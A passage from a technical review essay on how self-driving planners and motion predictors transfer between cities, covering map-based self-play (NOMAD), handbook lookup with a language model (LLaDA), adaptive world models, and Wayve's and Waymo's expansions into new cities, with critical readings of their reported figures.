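
The planners also receive different information. SparseDrive gets the car's own motion as an input, which is nearly enough on its own for a good open-loop score. In Yasarla and colleagues' comparison on the ordinary nuScenes test, AD-MLP, a small network that receives the car's motion but no images, has an error of 0.66 metres, against 0.65 for SparseDrive. SparseDrive is clearly better only on turns, at 0.85 metres against 1.13. A planner that mostly continues its current motion will lose little accuracy when the streets look different, so open-loop scores will make it look robust. UniAD's results are consistent with this, since its error is only 20% higher without Boston data, while the separate segmentation model loses over 40% of its score.

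This cannot explain Swin's error of 5.86 metres, however. VAD ran without the car's motion as an input in Yasarla and colleagues' tests, yet its error in Singapore was about a fifth of Swin's. VAD and SparseDrive learn to locate vehicles and lanes from labels, whereas LAW learns mainly from the driver's path and its own future features. Training on these labels may teach a backbone to find things that look similar in both cities. The map-based CoverNet, which doesn't use camera images, had an error only 13% higher in Singapore than in Boston.

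Swin's result for Boston to Singapore is an outlier, since the transfer losses in the other rows with a reference range from about 0.05 to 0.5 metres. It comes from one training run. The I-JEPA backbone pretrained on general photographs did almost exactly as badly, so the cause may lie in how LAW behaves with Boston's data rather than in supervised pretraining. Training the Swin version several times, with and without the car's speed as an input, would show whether the ninefold rise is typical.

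## Learning a new city from its map alone

Most of the adaptation methods so far need recordings from the target city, even if only the unlabelled camera images that RoCA uses. A lane map is easier to get. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested how well a planner can adapt to a new city using only its map. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a driving policy that imitates Boston drivers and has it practise in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, without any examples of Singapore driving.

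The policy uses vehicle tracks and a map instead of camera images. Every tenth of a second, it receives data on the car's state and goal, nearby vehicles, and up to 200 pieces of road within 100 metres, then chooses how far the car moves and turns. Wang and colleagues at Oxford, Delft and New York University first trained it by behaviour cloning on 3,200 nine-second scenes from nuPlan's Boston recordings, a total of eight hours of traffic.

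### Generating traffic from a map

The simulator needs cars with somewhere to go. For each piece of the Singapore map, a simple program creates them in four steps:

1. Link the lanes into a graph that shows which lane leads to which.
2. Draw a traffic density at random from a distribution for the whole city, and multiply it by the length of the lanes to get the number of moving vehicles.
3. Place the vehicles at random along the lanes with safe gaps between them, at speeds that average 85% of the speed limit. Add some parked cars.
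4. Give each moving vehicle a goal further along its lane or a connecting one, on average nine seconds away at its starting speed.

The program sets only each car's starting point and destination. Wang and colleagues generated eight scenes for each of 3,200 map pieces, 25,600 in total.

The policy then drives every moving vehicle in these scenes, a method called self-play. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more probable if it leads to a higher reward than expected. As the policy improves, the traffic around it also drives better. Training ran for a billion steps and took 72 hours on one data-centre graphics card, or the equivalent on several.

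### The reward and the pull towards Boston driving

At each step a car's reward is

r = 1.0 × (goal reached) − 0.75 × (collision) − 0.75 × (off the road),

where each bracket is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for comfort, speed, traffic lights or the correct side of the road, so a policy that maximised it alone might drive in ways no human does. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, had addressed this problem by penalising departures from a policy cloned from human driving. NOMAD uses the same kind of penalty and maximises

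J = J_reward − λ × average of KL(π₀ ‖ π), with KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_a π₀(a) log[π₀(a)/π(a)].

Here J_reward is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, π₀ is the original Boston policy, π is the policy in training, the sum runs over the possible actions a, and the weight λ is 0.08. The average covers the situations the new policy gets into during practice, so the penalty also applies on Singapore's roads.

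This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, so the order of the two policies matters. Suppose the Boston policy gives a 50% probability to continuing, 49% to slowing down and 1% to moving left in some scene. The table shows the divergence for two invented replacements.

| New policy | Continue | Slow down | Move left | Boston policy first | New policy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost stops slowing down | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
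| Often moves left | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.35 | 0.89 |

NOMAD puts the Boston policy first, which makes the penalty for giving up a common Boston action over four times the penalty for taking up a rare one. With the order reversed, taking up the rare action would carry the larger penalty. NOMAD's order suits a change of city because most of what Boston drivers do is still useful in Singapore, and the policy mainly has to add to it. But the penalty also discourages dropping habits that are wrong there, such as keeping right, so the reward has to outweigh it in those cases.

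### Results in Singapore

Wang and colleagues tested the policies in closed loop on 800 recorded scenes from Singapore. A run succeeded if the car came within two metres of its goal in nine seconds.

The realism score compares the simulated driving with what the human driver did in the same scene. It covers nine features, including speed, acceleration, distance to other road users and distance to the road edge. For each feature, the scoring program uses repeated runs to estimate how likely the policy is to produce the human's value. Collisions and leaving the road count double.

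| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 4.30% | 0.407 |
| Constant velocity | 19.45% | 0.615 |
| Cloned from Boston drivers | 42.25% | 0.680 |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 55.49% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.28% to 94.27% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Human drives, rounded to the policy's set of moves | 88.26% | 0.806 |

NOMAD has a range of scores because Wang and colleagues saved many versions of the policy during training and kept those that no other version beat on both scores. They chose these versions on the test scenes, which could inflate the results, but the success rates were nearly the same on another 800 scenes. NOMAD's best success rate is higher than that of the human drives only because rounding makes some of the human drives miss the goal, which they all reach without rounding.

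Most of the improvement comes from leaving the road less often. The table breaks down the failed runs by cause. A run with both a collision and a road departure counts in both rows.

| Failed runs | Boston to Singapore, cloned | Boston to Singapore, NOMAD | Singapore to Boston, cloned | Singapore to Boston, NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Collided | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
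| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |

These figures don't reflect some bad driving, because a run counts as a success if the car reaches its goal, even if it hits something or leaves the road on the way. The realism score does include collisions and road departures. Its map-related part rises from about 0.55 to above 0.87 during practice, so road departures must have become rarer overall.

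The policy's speed and acceleration, however, become less humanlike, and that part of the realism score falls from about 0.51 to 0.42. The reward for reaching the goal probably contributes to this, because it shrinks by 1% every tenth of a second. It is 0.61 after five seconds and 0.40 after nine, so training favors arriving sooner.

### The other directions

NOMAD also works when transferring from Singapore to Boston, though less well. It raises the success rate from 36.67% to between 72% and 89%, and realism from 0.659 to between 0.729 and 0.740. Success also varies more between training runs in Boston, with a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, compared with less than 2 in Singapore. From Singapore to Pittsburgh, NOMAD reaches a success rate of 80% to 86% and realism of 0.719 to 0.730. Realism scores can't be compared between cities, because recorded human drives also score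 differently in each.

The change of driving side explains little of the original drop in performance. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore scenes so that traffic kept right, the Boston policy's success rose only from 42.25% to 43.96%. Mirroring Boston for the Singapore policy raised success from 36.67% to 38.20%. Realism fell slightly in both cases. Some failures clearly come from the driving side, as when two cars on a Singapore road each drift to their right and meet head-on. But NOMAD also brings large gains in transfer between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right in both cities.

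### More than the loss from changing city

In Singapore, the policy cloned in Boston succeeds 13 percentage points less often than the policy cloned in Singapore. NOMAD raises the Boston policy's success rate by 45 to 52 points, three to four times that gap. Most of the gain must therefore come from improving a weak policy rather than from making up for the change of city. Even in Boston, where it trained, the cloned policy reaches its goal only 55.77% of the time.

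That weakness is unsurprising with only eight hours of traffic data, since Waymo's scaling experiments used 447,000 hours. A company with a large fleet would start from a much better policy, and NOMAD would probably add less to it, but no test in the paper starts from a strong policy.

A fairer comparison for NOMAD is a policy that gets both Singapore recordings and self-play. Wang and colleagues trained one by cloning the driving in 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes, then running self-play on generated and recorded scenes from the city. They show the result only as a plot, and describe its advantage over NOMAD as modest and much smaller than NOMAD's own gain. So self-play replaces most of what eight hours of local recordings would add. The experiment doesn't test how NOMAD would compare with a policy trained on hundreds of hours of recordings from the target city.

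### What the map and the human prior each contribute

A policy can learn to reach its goal by practising on the map alone. One that started from random weights and used no human driving data succeeded in about 99% of Singapore runs after some 600 million steps, more often than NOMAD. But its realism levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for NOMAD. Learning from Boston drivers therefore makes a policy drive more like a human but succeed slightly less often. This test removed both the Boston starting weights and the penalty for moving away from them, so it doesn't show which matters more. In a separate test, a heavier penalty increased realism and reduced success.

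When the cloned policy practised only in Boston, it improved somewhat in Singapore but stayed far below NOMAD. This is the best evidence that the target city's map matters, a question that Schlauch and colleagues' drivable-area prior had left open. However, the map may not explain the whole gap, because the Boston policy practised on recorded scenes and NOMAD on generated ones, which were more numerous and more varied. Practice on 25,600 generated Boston scenes would have isolated the effect of the map.

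The human prior may need very little data. A follow-up paper, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), trained policies on Waymo scenes with the same kind of penalty but no change of city. It measured how often these policies caused collisions with cars that replayed recorded human driving.

| Human driving used for the prior | Collisions caused by the policy |
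|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% |

Adding human driving data beyond the first half hour hardly helped. A company that sends a car to map a city will record far more than that. It could build the prior from this local driving instead of Boston's, which might capture some local habits, but neither study tested this.

### Meeting drivers who are not copies

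In the main tests the policy controls every moving vehicle, so each car meets only cars driven by the same policy. These cars can develop driving habits that no human has. If they all pass through narrow gaps at speed, they may do so safely, but a human driver there might brake or swerve.

Wang and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, the policy drives one car while the others replay their recorded movements. Success falls and realism rises, but NOMAD still does far better than the cloned policy for all three pairs of cities. The paper gives these results only as plots. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's earlier experiment, which involved no change of city, indicates how large such a drop can be:

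| Training | Goal reached among copies | Goal reached among recorded cars | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 85.7% | 67.4% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human prior | 86.7% | 76.3% | 6.4% | 14.7% |

The human prior makes almost no difference when the other cars are driven by copies of the same model, but it makes a large difference when they replay recorded human driving. This is a good reason to keep the prior in NOMAD, even though practice without it gives a higher success rate in the main tests. However, recorded cars cannot react to the cars around them, so they sometimes hit a car that has done nothing wrong.

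The second test pairs policies from five separate training runs. Success changes by at most half a percentage point compared with pairing each policy with itself, so the policies do not depend on conventions specific to one run. But all five started from Boston driving and practised on the same map with the same reward, so they could share a convention that Singapore drivers do not follow, which this test would not reveal.

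### How realistic the test is

NOMAD does use some information from Singapore recordings, but no driving paths to copy. The nuPlan maps have no speed limits, so Wang and colleagues substituted the highest starting speed recorded on each piece of map. They also estimated traffic density from recorded scenes. A company could get speed limits and traffic density from public sources. Moderate errors in the density made almost no difference to the results, but large errors clearly reduced success.

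All the Singapore scenes come from one district, one-north, so the policy was trained and tested on the same road network. This is fair for a method that assumes a map, but it means the result applies only to roads in the simulator.

The generated traffic is also easy to tell apart from real traffic. In a typical generated scene, every vehicle is moving at the start, compared with half in the recordings, and the nearest neighbour is 124 metres away instead of 27. It is impressive that the policy does well in recorded scenes after training on such crude traffic. But the recorded scenes are also quiet, with a median of three vehicles each, so the results provide little evidence of how the policy would perform in dense traffic.

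The simulator leaves out several other difficulties:

- The policy receives exact positions, with none of the camera problems that affected the planners moved between Boston and Singapore.
- It moves the car directly, by up to two metres in any direction per step, without a model of tyres or steering.
- The generator places only vehicles, so the policy gets no practice with pedestrians or cyclists.
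- The maps do not mark kerbside parking. Faced with a row of parked cars, the policy can be so cautious that it runs out of time.

The map also leaves out local customs. If NOMAD practised on a map of Pittsburgh, the copies would have to work out who goes first when one car turns left across another's path. Any order that avoids collisions would earn the full reward, so they might not learn the one Pittsburgh drivers use. Wang and colleagues list driving culture among the method's limitations. Two earlier methods draw local knowledge from the traffic code and the behaviour of nearby cars, which are also easy to obtain.

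### Reading the driver's handbook

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, which uses a language model to revise a driving plan according to local traffic law. LLaDA needs no training and takes only text as input, namely the current plan, a description of the scene, any unexpected event, and the local driver's handbook. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, a search finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 rewrites the plan to comply. For example, if a car from California plans to turn right at a red light in New York City, LLaDA tells it to wait unless a sign permits the turn.

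GPT-Driver, a planner made by fine-tuning a language model, was trained on nuScenes data from Singapore and tested in Boston. There, LLaDA's advice reduced the planner's average open-loop error from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and its collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Differences this small could easily be chance, and Li and colleagues give no measure of variation.

Open-loop error may be a poor test of the idea. The two cities' laws usually require the same driving, and a plan that breaks a rule at one junction barely changes the average error over thousands of scenes. Counting traffic violations before and after the advice would be more informative. The other evidence is a survey in which 24 people judged LLaDA's instructions in eight situations. They rated the instructions as strictly following the local law in about 70% of answers, and as very or extremely helpful in 83%.

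LLaDA is too slow to run in a car's control loop, and it depends on an accurate description of the scene. It can also use only written rules. A driving handbook covers turning on red but is unlikely to cover informal customs about who goes first at left turns.

### Learning from the cars nearby

Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured how driving behaviour differs between nuPlan's four cities. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a car follows the one ahead, to the recordings from each. The formula sets the car's acceleration to

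A [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(AB)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv how fast that gap is closing. The desired gap s* depends on the minimum gap s₀ and the time headway T. A and B are the limits on acceleration and braking. The last column of the table gives s* when both cars travel at 5 metres per second.

| City | Minimum gap (m) | Headway (s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Braking (m/s²) | Desired gap at 5 m/s (m) |
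|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Boston | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Singapore | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The cities do differ, but the fitted numbers are hard to read as descriptions of drivers. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that Boston drivers follow more closely than Pittsburgh drivers, and the distances they measured in the recordings support this. But the fitted formula gives Boston drivers a larger desired gap than Pittsburgh drivers at any steady speed above one metre per second.

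The AdaptiveDriver planner does not need to be told which city it is in. It builds on PDM-C, a rule-based planner that generates many candidate paths, simulates the next few seconds for each and picks the one with the best score. PDM-C assumes that other cars will keep their current velocity. AdaptiveDriver instead uses a network to assign the scene to one of 16 driving styles, based on the last two seconds of nearby traffic. Each style has its own parameters for the formula that predicts how other cars will move. Sixteen styles worked better than one per city, because drivers also vary within a city.

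Vasudevan and colleagues trained this network on three cities and tested the planner in the fourth. They used no recordings from the fourth city in training, although Wang and colleagues write that AdaptiveDriver needs recordings from a new city for calibration. The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score out of 100, first with simulated traffic that reacts to the car and then with recorded traffic that doesn't.

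| Tested in | PDM-C, reactive | Trained on other three, reactive | Trained on all four, reactive | PDM-C, recorded | Trained on other three, recorded | Trained on all four, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 90.59 | 92.02 | 92.42 | 92.94 | 91.60 | 92.39 |
| Boston | 94.45 | 96.23 | 96.44 | 95.56 | 96.22 | 96.39 |
| Singapore | 94.15 | 95.12 | 95.20 | 93.49 | 95.05 | 95.22 |
| Las Vegas | 95.21 | 97.21 | 97.25 | 95.95 | 96.55 | 96.61 |

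With reactive traffic, leaving out a city lowers AdaptiveDriver's score by at most 0.40 points, and the planner keeps at least 78% of its advantage over PDM-C. The loss is small partly because most of the planner consists of rules that do not change with the training data.

The reactive test also favours AdaptiveDriver. The simulated cars in nuPlan follow the Intelligent Driver Model (Karnchanachari and colleagues), the same formula the planner uses to predict them. Their parameters are the same in every city, so the test largely leaves out local driving styles. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *nuPlan-R* that such traffic is rigid and much less varied than real traffic. Cars that respond only to the vehicle ahead often behave uncooperatively at junctions, and Peng and colleagues replaced them with a learned traffic model.

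With recorded traffic, which does contain local behaviour, the result for Pittsburgh is different. AdaptiveDriver scores 1.34 points lower than PDM-C when it has not trained on Pittsburgh, and 0.55 lower when it has. Feng and colleagues' predictors also did badly in Pittsburgh after training in other cities. Two seconds of traffic can show how closely a driver follows the car ahead, but not who will go first at a left turn. That depends on local custom, which a formula that reacts only to the car ahead cannot represent.

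## Commercial fleets entering new cities

A company that moves its cars to a new city faces unfamiliar roads, rules and driving habits all at once, usually with little local data. Waymo and Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for carmakers, have both done this. Almost all the figures on how well their cars drove come from the companies themselves.

### Wayve's first 90 cities

Wayve's software is an end-to-end planner that works without high-definition maps. In 2025 the company set out to drive a single model in 500 cities by the end of the year without retraining it for any of them. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers the first 90, which its cars visited in 90 days across Europe, North America and Asia. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours, or about 110 hours per city. Half of the driving was in dense urban areas, and all of it was under human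 supervision.

"No retraining" is a looser standard than zero-shot transfer, because the model may already have trained on data from the city. Wayve's own fleets had collected data in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and carmakers and other fleets supplied more data. The table converts Wayve's percentages into approximate numbers of cities.

| Earlier data from the city | Share | Cities |
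|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 13 |
| Only sparse data from partners | 47% | 42 |
| The rest | 39% | 35 |

The first two rows add up to almost exactly the 62% of cities that Wayve describes as new to its test fleet. Only about 13 of the 90 cities were zero-shot in the strict sense, and even for those the model may have trained on data from a neighbouring town. In a funding announcement the following February, Wayve (2026) claimed to be the first company to drive zero-shot in over 500 cities in a single year.

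The counts of cities and hours don't measure how well the model drove. A supervisor can take over whenever the car makes a mistake, so a city where supervisors took over every few minutes would still count as one of the 90. Comparing cities would require knowing the distance driven between interventions in each, and how much data the model already had from there.

### Five hundred hours in the United States

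Wayve began its move to the United States in October 2024. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving AI Company Testing Tech in the US*, it sent a small fleet to San Francisco and the Bay Area with a human test driver in every car.

Wayve's model had learned to drive in Britain, on the left. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, it did poorly at first without any US data, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of it. A further 400 hours "led to a 40X improvement". This could mean 40 times the original level, with the last 400 hours contributing a factor of eight, or 40 times the level after 100 hours, which is 200 times the original.

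Neither account defines the measure. If it were the distance between interventions, a 40-fold improvement could take a car from one kilometre to 40, or from 100 kilometres to 4,000. A large multiple can mostly reflect a poor starting point, and a car that needs an intervention every 40 kilometres is still far too unreliable to run without a driver.

Wayve's press release, carried in Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, describes the model's performance after 500 hours as "approaching" its performance in Britain. EV Magazine instead reports that the two were equal. Both compare the model only with its own performance in Britain, so neither accounts for any difference in difficulty between the two countries.

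Wayve collected its 500 hours of driving data in eight weeks. That is a small sample for a company, but it is about 90 times the length of nuScenes and more than 60 times the eight hours of Boston driving that NOMAD started from. The result therefore doesn't show what a company could do with a few hundred short samples.

The American tests are also the clearest documented case here of local rules and roads causing trouble. The model had to learn four-way stops, right turns on a red light and merging from short freeway on-ramps. EV Magazine reports that its pass rates on such manoeuvres rose considerably as the US training data grew from 10 to 500 hours. Wayve's model learned from examples the kind of rules that LLaDA looked up in a driver's handbook.

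### Germany and Japan

Wayve reports that its model performed three times as well in its first tests in Germany, without any German training data, as in its first tests in the United States. The company credits the more varied training data, which by then came from both Britain and the United States.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Germans drive on the right, as Americans do, so the model had already adapted to the hardest change, switching sides of the road. German roads may also have been easier for it. Testing two models in Germany, one trained on British and American data and the other on the same amount of American data alone, would show whether the variety of training data also helped. According to the press release, though, training on data from all three countries improved performance in each of them more than local data alone did. Feng and colleagues' pooled predictors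 improved similarly on the smaller datasets, but the release gives no figures to compare with theirs.

The next country was Japan, where traffic drives on the left. According to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025), the cars completed their first drives on the first day, without maps, and a month later the model's performance had doubled on an internal measure. EVMagz adds that only 1% of the data was local by then. After three months, Wayve had a single model for all its markets, with 2% of the model's data from Japan.

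These percentages are hard to interpret without the total hours. One per cent of 10,000 hours is 100 hours, but one per cent of 100,000 hours is 1,000 hours, twice the American sample. In Schlauch and colleagues' experiments, the number of samples mattered more than the percentage.

EVMagz also lists Wayve's performance gains by country. The third column below shows these gains as multiples of the starting level, and the last column shows each multiple divided by Britain's.

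| Country | Reported gain | Multiple of starting level | Relative to Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 275% | 3.75 | 1.50 |
| United States | 210% | 3.10 | 1.24 |
| Germany | 190% | 2.90 | 1.16 |
| Britain | 150% | 2.50 | 1.00 |

Performance in Britain, which the model was already adapted to, improved by a factor of 2.5. If Wayve used the same measure and the same starting model everywhere, most of the gain in Japan came from general improvements to the model, and only a factor of 1.5 was specific to Japan. The figures are also maximums ("up to"), so some of the differences between countries may come from which results Wayve chose to report.

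### Paying passengers in London

Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. The cars can go anywhere in the city except its airports, according to Wayve's launch statement (2026). Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial.

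Every car has a licensed driver at the wheel. A photograph in Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows one with his hands ready to intervene. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which by law need a driver who stays responsible for the whole journey. Popa calls the reason legal rather than technical, which is true of the licence, but Wayve and Uber chose private hire licensing even though a scheme for driverless trials had been open since 15 May. We can't tell from their choice whether the software was ready to drive alone.

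Wayve also has its headquarters and one of its own data-collection fleets in London. The service tests its software in a familiar city, so a good result would be little evidence of how well the software drives in the 13 cities from which Wayve had no data.

The most substantial outside scrutiny of the move to London is the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee notes that operators base their safety claims on studies in US cities, and it is unconvinced that the results will carry over to London's complex road network. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, also questioned the companies' claims in evidence to the committee.

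Witnesses told the committee of hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres that caused risk, and disjointed interactions with the emergency services. London's old and crowded streets could well make a car hesitate, but so could a planner that its developers have made deliberately cautious. The reports point to a problem with London only if the same software drives more confidently elsewhere. They are a reason to collect figures by city, but they don't yet show that the software failed to transfer.

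### Waymo in Tokyo and London

Waymo usually enters a city in stages. It maps the streets, drives them with a person at the wheel, lets employees ride and then opens the service to the public. Tokyo is its first city with left-hand traffic, and its cars there still have a person at the wheel.

In December 2024, Waymo agreed to work with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reports that trials have run on public roads in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025 and that the test cars still had Nihon Kotsu drivers on board in September 2026. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo details supervised autonomous robo-taxi trials in Tokyo*, the driving software is adapting to local road conditions while Waymo validates its safety with the Waymo Foundation Model, the large model behind the software.

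The three companies plan to start a driverless service in 2027 and eventually expand it to about 100 cars. A Chinese news report by 青山 (2026), *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务*, says the date depends on national and local regulators and on further validation of the technology and the companies' joint operations. Waymo has a second Japanese project with Toyota, also planned for 2027. News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* says the two companies have not yet decided where those taxis will run.

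Wayve's and Waymo's timelines aren't directly comparable because they end at different milestones. Wayve's one-day figure refers to a first supervised drive. Waymo's cars have been on Tokyo's roads since April 2025, and at least 20 months will have passed before anyone rides in one without a driver. Some of that time goes into permits, depots, staff training and customer support, so it doesn't measure how well the model transferred. These Waymo announcements give dates, wards and fleet size, but no Tokyo figure equivalent to Wayve's 500 hours.

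Waymo is also preparing for London, where several companies are trying to bring robotaxis, according to CBS News' *Robotaxis are on the road to London* (2026). A driverless service would need a government permit and Transport for London's consent. According to Popa, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London by early September 2026. In October, the London Assembly committee wrote that no fully autonomous passenger service had started anywhere in Europe.

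### Crash rates in a new city

Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) describes the company's AI as "demonstrably safe". Waymo's safety record comes from American cities, and applying it to London would require knowing how the crash rates of both its fleet and human drivers differ there.

A safety percentage averaged over a fleet's established cities could be correct and still mislead a regulator in the next city. Suppose, using invented rates, that a fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres in a city where human drivers have 2, which makes it 75% safer than they are. If it moves to a city where human drivers have only 1 and its own rate stays the same, it is 50% safer. If its rate also doubles because the roads are unfamiliar, it has no advantage left.

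The figures Wayve has released compare countries instead of cities and leave out crashes, so they can't show whether new places are more dangerous than established ones. A small trial would not settle the question quickly. If each of the 15 London cars drove 100 kilometres a day, they would cover about 550,000 kilometres in a year. At one injury crash per million kilometres, the chance of a year without one would be 58%. At twice that rate, it would be 33%. A first year without an injury crash would therefore be only weak evidence that the cars had the lower rate, even before allowing for crashes that the drivers at the wheel prevented.

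### Why a fleet is a poor test of its predictor

Even good crash data for every city would not show how well the motion predictor had transferred, because the company designs the rest of the operation to keep the predictor's mistakes from causing harm.

Limiting a fleet's routes can by itself hide how much worse a predictor performs in a new city. Suppose a predictor makes one dangerous error per 1,000 kilometres in its home city and four in a new one, and three of those four happen at a handful of awkward junctions. If the company keeps its cars away from these junctions, the error rate in the new city falls to the home city's rate. The fleet then appears to drive equally well in both cities, although the predictor's error rate across the whole new city is four times as high.

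Detailed maps also give driving software a lot of local knowledge before it carries its first passenger. A company can survey every lane and mark places where cars should slow down. NOMAD's results in Singapore showed how much a planner can learn from a map alone. Waymo's cars use detailed maps and Wayve's don't, so their intervention counts aren't directly comparable.

People deal with many of the mistakes that remain. A driver at the wheel can brake before a wrong prediction leads to a crash, and a driverless car can stop when its software's confidence is low and get instructions from a remote worker. These cases may not appear in crash records. Counting interventions captures more of them, but safety drivers differ in how early they take over, so a nervous driver in an unfamiliar city could raise the count even if the software is good.

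The errors can also come from other parts of the driving system. A car that brakes for no visible reason may have predicted that a pedestrian would step out, or its perception system may have misclassified a sign as a pedestrian. An end-to-end planner such as Wayve's may have no separate prediction to check.

Companies with a separate predictor could easily and directly measure how much accuracy it loses in a new city. A company could run the predictor it already uses in America on its first week of recordings from Tokyo and report minADE and negative log-likelihood. It could then run a later version, trained on Tokyo data, on the same recordings to provide the reference that the published fleet figures lack.
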